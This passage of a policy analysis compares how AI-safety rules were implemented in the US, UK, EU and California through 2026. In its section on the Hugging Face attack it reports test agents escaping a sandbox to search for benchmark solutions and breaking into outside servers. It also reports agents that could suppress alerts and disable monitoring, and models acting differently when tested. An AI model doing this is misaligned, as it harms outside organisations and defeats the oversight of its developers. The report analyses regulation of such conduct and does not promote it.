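The centre also returned to loss of control in its published work that month. With the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI. The practices cover agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under the practices, companies should watch for such behaviour, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify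 the government.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

The British government's November 2023 paper founding the UK AI Safety Institute gave it four subjects to test: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and discrimination. The institute was also to do basic safety research and share information with other governments.

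On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

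He was largely right about the institute's testing. Its main published results from 2024 already concerned chemistry, biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the weakness of models' safeguards. The founding paper had not listed freedom of speech as a subject for testing, so ruling it out removed little. Dropping discrimination was a real loss, because the paper had listed it, but it had never been a large part of the institute's published work.

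The institute's work on loss of control grew, although it was not among the main examples in Kyle's announcement. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain computing power, copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down. Its research agenda the following month included autonomous systems, methods for controlling models that may be working against their operators, and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). In July it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for outside researchers, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million with help from companies and other partners.

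In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that models were improving rapidly on tests related to self-replication but might still fail to self-replicate in the real world. The unauthorised actions by AI agents that it disclosed in July 2026 also concerned loss of control.

Work on manipulation also continued. The research agenda covers AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, including emotional dependence on chatbots, so the name change did not end all work on harm to individuals.

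The change at the UK institute looks more like ordinary drift inside a continuing body, or what Galvin and Hacker call conversion, than coalitional drift. A Conservative government founded the institute and Kyle, a Labour minister, renamed it, but Labour had already run it for seven months, and the staff and most of the programme stayed the same. The timing also suggests other influences, because Kyle acted three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, while the British government was courting AI companies to promote growth.

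### Grades on the five-step scale

Neither institute can fine a company, so step two here means that the institute does the work its founders assigned to it. The table compares the 2023 order and the institutes' founding missions with the situation in early November 2026.

| Strand | Grade | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| US order: reporting by developers | 5 | Repeal |
| US order: guidance on hiring by contractors | 5 | Repeal |
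| US order: safeguards for agencies' own AI | 3 | Repeal, then replacement |
| US centre: cyber, chemical and biological misuse | 2 | Little change in the mission |
| US centre: loss of control | 3 | Coalitional drift, partly reversed in 2026 |
| US centre: discrimination | 5 | Coalitional drift |
| UK institute: cyber, chemical and biological misuse | 2 | Little change |
| UK institute: crime, including fraud and child abuse | 1 | Drift |
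| UK institute: loss of control | 2 | Growth within the original mission |
| UK institute: discrimination | 5 | Drift |

The grade for cyber, chemical and biological misuse in the United States is the least certain, because the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations and outsiders cannot tell how much work it does in secret.

In both institutes, the discrimination strand did worse than any of the catastrophe strands, contrary to the hypothesis. It was probably the easiest to drop because neither institute had done much work on it and other bodies already enforced discrimination law.

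### Whether security agencies protect work on catastrophe

One explanation for this pattern is that security agencies protect work on catastrophic risk when governments change. They have money and work closely with ministers, and politicians of every party want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. A less hopeful possibility is that they protect only work on threats that involve an enemy. A spy agency knows how to respond to a hostile state that steals a model, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control may have no enemy behind it.

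From June 2025 until the autumn of 2026, the US centre's public record mostly supported the less hopeful view. Lutnick's list consisted of weapons, cyberattacks and foreign influence. The practices of October 2026 are evidence against that view, because the NSA helped write guidance for agents that misbehave without being told to.

But this guidance covers only part of the problem. It adapts methods for responding to cyberattacks, and an agent that bypasses its controls looks much like an intruder in a computer network. Those methods start from a visible incident, so they are of little use against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The guidance also appeared soon after that summer's incidents with AI agents. As the multitask model would predict, those incidents may explain it better than any lasting interest among security agencies.

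The British case shows that a body with "Security" in its name can expand its research on loss of control. It is much weaker evidence about security agencies, because the institute is part of the science and technology department and employs many researchers from universities and AI companies. Those researchers' professional interests may have protected this work more than the new name did.

The US centre now works with the NSA, so it could provide a better test of whether security agencies protect work on risks other than hostile actors. They will have done so if the centre starts testing models for hidden deception and continues through a few years without a major incident. The public could check this only if the centre resumed publishing its results.

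## What the EU enforced first and what it postponed

The EU's AI Office can make a developer hand over a model for testing and can have the developer fined for refusing. Neither the US centre nor the British institute can do this. The Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a few days after an amendment postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, including the checks meant to stop hiring software from discriminating. The Office's first requests covered copyright as well as safety, several bans that protect rights stayed in force, and legislators, not the Office, postponed the high-risk duties. It would therefore be too simple to say that the EU enforced its catastrophe provisions and shelved its rights provisions.

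### The powers since August 2026

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, backed by fines, that the Office can use in sequence. In practice it starts with informal talks:

1. The Office discusses compliance with the company. The Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
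2. It requests documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, and a deadline.
3. It evaluates the model under Article 92 if the information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of outside experts has warned of a systemic risk.
4. Under Article 93, it requires the company to comply with a duty, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding.
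5. The Commission fines the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which owns Google, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request as for breaching the duties themselves, which is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Mondaq gives this maximum, but Christoph wrongly gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million. The Commission would probably send a second request before fining anyone, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

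The Commission set out how evaluations work in an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own staff have, or more. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that saw the tests could train its model to pass them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with the company in the previous 12 months.

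The Act already allowed access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. The regulation mostly spells out this existing power more precisely, but in a way that favours thorough testing. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures on preliminary evidence, such as keeping a model off the market. A company that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

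### The first requests

The AI Office most likely sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A spokesman said the same day that the requests had gone out, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

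One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent a person or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The other set concerned copyright and the required summaries of training data. Many providers had published little or nothing of these summaries.

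| | Safety and security | Training data and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models, number not published | More than 30 companies |
| How the Office chose them | It left out some companies with which it was already in close contact | They had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions |
| Demands | Details of security, outside evaluation and monitoring | A summary of training data and an account of how they comply with copyright rules |
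| Reported follow-up by early December | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | None |

Boursorama and Borak give the figure of more than 30 for copyright and safety together, while Euractiv and Mondaq give it for copyright alone. Both could be correct if most companies that received the safety questions also received the copyright ones. Mätzler describes the questions on systemic risk as additional, which fits this explanation.

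The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays the report, the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects in October that the August safety requests had covered, so Euronews was probably naming two of the original recipients, not describing a new round of requests.

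On 6 November, the Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. By then all the companies had answered the August safety questions, and the Office was analysing their replies.

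Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, so the Office would also need to check how well they monitor their own tests.

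Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The difficulty is probably that the agents escaped during tests, and the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. A company could rely on this exclusion if the model was still unreleased, but could hardly do so if it was already selling the same model in the EU.

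Virkkunen may have overstated the Act's requirements in another respect. She told the Portuguese reporters that it obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, but that requirement comes from the voluntary code, not from Article 55. Her remark has no legal force, but if the Office demanded outside testing from a company that had not signed the code, such as Meta, implementation would have made a provision on catastrophic risk stricter than the enacted text.

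### What a count of requests can show

The Office sent more requests about copyright than about catastrophic risk, but this mainly reflects how many companies each duty covers and how easily officials can spot a breach, rather than the Office's priorities. Every provider must publish a training summary, and anyone can check whether it has done so, while the duties on systemic risk cover only a few providers. Some of those few received no request because they were already talking to the Office.

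Requests also differ in how much work they take. Suppose the Office sends 30 copyright requests about missing summaries, and an official spends two days on each, for a total of 60 days. Suppose it also sends five requests about security, and each takes 30 days because engineers have to check the answers, for a total of 150 days. Copyright would then account for six out of every seven requests but less than a third of the work.

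Follow-up is a better guide to the Office's priorities, and the reported follow-up has concerned safety. This fits what observers expected. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported in July that safety and security would come first. But the summer's incidents would have put pressure on any regulator to ask questions, so it is hard to tell how much attention the Office would have given to safety without them.

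### The postponed duties and the new ban

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had called for a two-year pause. That September, 31 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, urged the Commission to keep to the timetable, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. Virkkunen also opposed a delay at the time but stressed that the technical standards had to be ready, as MLex reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

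Two months later the Commission proposed the delay. It cited its commitment to competitiveness and to lighter burdens on people, businesses and administrations (European Commission, 2025). Under its original proposal, the new start date for the high-risk duties would depend on when standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the Annex III uses. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

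The postponement was a formal amendment rather than drift, but late standards contributed to it by giving supporters of a delay their best argument. Delays in implementation can therefore weaken a duty indirectly, by giving legislators a reason to amend it.

The business leaders had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but these took effect on time in August 2025, and the Omnibus left the Office's powers to enforce them intact. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the code of practice was finished and most of the leading developers had signed it, so the argument about missing guidance no longer applied to these duties.

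The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security noted that in January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after sexualised images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the maximum fine for breaching it is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on systemic risk.

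On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A count of requests under the AI Act alone would therefore miss some of the Commission's work on AI and individual rights. National authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcing the ban. When the ban took effect, the Commission had published only draft guidelines on it, which were open for comment until January 2027.

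### Staff and outside expertise

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary answer in June, put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the size of the safety and compliance teams combined.

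The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission estimated that this would take 53 more full-time posts, according to a working paper from the Council of the EU. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 additional employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If the new duties take up all 38, the team that deals with systemic risk will be no larger than before.

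The staff's background in cybersecurity could also affect which catastrophic risks get attention. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity and that biological weapons were a more serious danger for the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This fits the multitask model's prediction about cyberattacks. But the questions about escaped agents also concern loss of control, so cybersecurity and loss of control overlap in the Office's first cases.

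Before August the Office depended on companies to let it test their models. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced an agreement on access to its Mythos model. The British institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

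The Office can now demand access, but it also needs evaluators and a secure place for them to work. In September the Commission said it was building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it has also sought outside contractors for technical work on AI safety, and that part of the tender is for evaluating agents. Contractors can fill gaps in expertise quickly, but few people are qualified to test frontier models, and some of them will have worked for the developers.

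The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission can appoint as evaluators without a separate selection process. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

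The Commission also publishes studies on how to interpret the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published on 28 October, examines the commitment to decide who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code divides this responsibility into four parts: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking that the arrangements work. The study analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

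Such a study is not binding, but if officials used the checklist to judge companies, the code could become stricter in practice without being amended. Companies that treated the checklist as complete might also fill in an organisation chart without changing their decisions about risk.

### The dispute over how firmly to enforce

In July 2026 researchers and civil society organisations sent a letter urging Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules' credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks but warned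 against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had not yet been a visible warning of them.

The Commission prefers to begin with dialogue and told Soares that it wanted this to be "constructive". This approach makes sense because companies know more than officials about how their models work, and a small office cannot take every dispute to court. Informal talks also give a company a chance to admit a problem early.

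The talks before August had mixed results, however. In March, according to Bertuzzi (2026), an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training data summary that the Act already required. The companies risked little by waiting, because the Commission could not yet fine them. By August, more than 30 companies still had neither published a summary nor joined the talks, so dialogue alone had not been enough to make every company meet one of the Act's simpler duties.

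The US government is pressing the EU in the opposite direction. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are also American, so a large fine on one of them under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response.

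There is little evidence so far that the pressure has weakened enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission sent its first requests a few weeks after Trump's threat and followed them with harder questions to two American companies. But a request is a milder step than the fine Trump objected to. A better test will come if the Office finds a serious breach and has to choose between imposing a penalty and accepting a promise to improve.

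Christoph compares the situation with the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties for large platforms taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. By that standard, the absence of fines as of December 2026 is weak evidence about the Office's resolve. On 9 November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. If none has begun by August 2027 despite serious gaps in the companies' answers, the letter's claim that the Office is too cautious will be better supported.

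### Grades on the five-step scale

These grades compare each provision with the Act as amended, in early December 2026 (2 is operative and 4 is not applied).

| Provision | Main concern | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risk | Catastrophe | 2 | The Office has questioned providers and can have them fined |
| Reporting of serious incidents by providers in the systemic-risk class | Catastrophe | 2 | Companies have filed reports, although the Commission lacks a full picture |
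| Summaries of training data | Copyright | 2 | The Office has questioned companies that did not publish one |
| The original eight bans, such as social scoring | Rights | 2 | The AI Office and national authorities can enforce them |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Rights | 2 | Legislators added it, and it now applies |
| High-risk duties for hiring, exams and credit | Rights | 4 | Legislators postponed them |
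| High-risk duties for critical infrastructure | Catastrophe | 4 | Legislators postponed them |

One of the three catastrophe provisions and one of the three rights provisions in the table are at step four. The counts are equal, but the postponed duties on hiring, exams and credit contain most of the Act's protection against everyday discrimination. The loss for rights organisations, which came entirely from amendment, was therefore larger than it appears from the table, at least until December 2027.

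The number of companies facing a heavy cost predicts these grades better than the type of harm does. That number is large for the high-risk duties and small for the systemic-risk duties. The bans also fit, because few companies wanted to sell the forbidden systems. However, the delay in the standards would also explain the pattern, since only the high-risk duties in the table depended on them.

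## State frontier AI laws as a comparison

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic risk. Both apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they contain almost no duties on copyright or discrimination, so competition with other goals in the same law cannot explain any weakening of their provisions on catastrophic risk.

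Even under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, provisions on catastrophic risk compete with other priorities. The state's emergency office also has to prepare for wildfires and earthquakes, and the Attorney General enforces hundreds of other laws. SB 53 itself has one provision unrelated to catastrophe, a plan for a public computing cloud called CalCompute.

### What California cut before enactment

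In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill. It would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors and build a way to shut their models down, and it would have clarified their liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could restrict innovation at large companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He then convened a group of experts, and their report led to SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

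SB 53 also changed on its way through the legislature. In July 2025, the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By September, legislators had lowered the death threshold to 50 and redirected the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the committee's later analysis. The lower threshold made the bill slightly stronger, but legislators also removed a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

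Another cut, which mattered more for implementation, was the Attorney General's power to redefine key terms by regulation, which appeared in earlier drafts according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. This prevents an Attorney General from narrowing the law by redefining its terms, but also from widening it.

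### What the law requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set a standard for the framework. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Cal OES runs two reporting channels (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers use the first to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and members of the public can use it too. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers use the second to send summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models they use in-house.

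A developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the office has received or how it responded.

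Only the Attorney General can enforce developers' duties under SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

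### The choices left to California's agencies

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports SB 53 and advises California on how to implement it. It names three early choices that will shape the law for years: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort the information they receive about incidents.

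The first choice can depend on how officials count computing. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in the total, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune is above the threshold of 10^26. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the computing it used to generate artificial training data. If the original training took 7 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning took 2 × 10^25 and generating the data took 3 × 10^25, the law would apply only if data generation counted.

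The second choice affects enforcement. Suppose one company promises to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release", while another names the test, the score it would treat as dangerous and the safeguards it would add. If the second company broke its promise, the Attorney General could easily show it, but the first could argue that almost any test kept its promise. Because the law binds companies to their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write vague ones. If officials accept vague frameworks, the duty could weaken without any change to the law's text.

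Sorting incidents takes little effort as long as companies have to report very few. If California required reports on every loss of control during testing, Cal OES might receive hundreds a year and would need engineers to find the serious ones.

The state may recruit some of these specialists from the small group that already advises it. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that Michael Chen, one of the report's 13 writers, has since joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have joined Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Dean Ball, one of the five advisers, is now at OpenAI.

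These job moves can help a small constituency, because a regulator that hires a specialist in catastrophic risk is more likely to understand the provisions on it. They also help companies, which gain people who know how officials think. The disclosures show overlap among the people who advise the regulator, work for it, fund research on it and answer to it, though they do not show that anyone's advice was biased. A job move may therefore affect implementation as much as a written comment does.

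### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the platform's technical reconstruction:

1. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model with reduced safeguards.
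2. The agents found a way out of the sandbox to an outside system, from which they could reach Hugging Face.
3. They apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions and went looking for them instead of doing the assigned task.
4. They used two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run their own code on a server.

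Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, and they were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July and has since said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

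Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, other incidents involving the company's agents affected the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. On 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

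By mid-November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but it had told the Attorney General about more than 80. Most of these cases were not necessarily attacks on anyone.

### Why the attack fell outside SB 53

California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) list three kinds:

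- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation and resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent could break into a hundred companies without causing an incident of the third kind, as long as nobody was hurt.

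The statute also covers a fourth kind of incident, which does not require an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps have argued that the July agents fitted this description, though escaping through a flaw in a sandbox is not necessarily deception, and there is little public evidence that the agents misled OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a better candidate, OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

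Apart from that fourth kind, the gap has been in the statute since legislators wrote the injury requirement in 2025. The same attack would also have fallen outside the definition on the day the law took effect. Cal OES did not narrow the definition, and neither it nor the Attorney General had the power to widen it. The gap became more important after the law passed because agents became much better at hacking. That change was not policy drift, since it did not remove anything that the law had covered.

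We can also infer little from the gap about how fast the state learns of a famous attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the attack publicly by 21 July, sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. A wider reporting duty would have been more useful for the dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment.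 It also accuses OpenAI of answering Bonta's subpoenas with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted documents.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found. It told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

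Bonta sued under two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. The first covers misleading statements and other unlawful or unfair business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. The second covers conduct that harms a considerable number of people. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named OpenAI entities.

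These penalties could be small. If the court counted one violation per entity for each of 80 incidents, the two entities would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be much higher if the court counted a violation for each customer who relied on a misleading promise. But for a company of OpenAI's size, a court order on how it tests models would matter far more than either sum.

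The suit therefore shows that California will use its enforcement powers after a serious incident, but it is only weak evidence about SB 53's enforcement. If the nuisance claim succeeds, judges could also establish some of the legal responsibility for harm that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. That would strengthen protection against catastrophe through a law that does not mention AI.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

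In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

In September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some he had vetoed in 2024, by 16 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November. The table compares the report's main proposals with SB 53 and draws on CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

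| Subject | SB 53 today | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Usually only those with injuries or catastrophic harm | A wider range |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Companies write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Independent testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | State officials can order one |
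| AI that designs AI | Covered only through general duties on risk | The state can limit it, and developers disclose the computing they use for it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for contractors and former employees too |

Independent testing raises the problem of who chooses the tester. At a hearing in October, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The report suggests the state could license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings.

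UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which officials could order a shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would investigate afterwards.

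This power would probably not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not know about it until Hugging Face contacted it. In September OpenAI noticed the escape, but two hours is very little time for officials to gather evidence and issue an order. Better monitoring and an automatic stop inside the company would have helped more in both cases. A state power to shut models down is more useful when a developer knows about a danger and refuses to act.

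None of these proposals is law. On 23 November Newsom said that his staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were not due back until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

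### Whether visible incidents expand the law

The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far that an incident can rebuild support for catastrophe provisions. Newsom now supports outside testing and a shutdown mechanism, which were both in the bill he vetoed. OpenAI has asked for a broader law. The recommendations concentrate on agents that escape control and on AI that speeds up its own development, which closely matches the incidents.

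But several other things changed at the same time. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and calling for regulation sets him apart from President Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development and outside evaluators, and a researcher left the company, warning that AI could kill all humans. More of the industry had also come to accept outside evaluation since 2024. The incidents probably contributed to some of these changes, so it is hard to say how much would have happened without the incidents.

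The increase in legal duties has been much smaller than the increase in support. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In September he ordered agencies to speed up both, according to Random Lengths News. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, before the attack, though the attack may have helped them become law.

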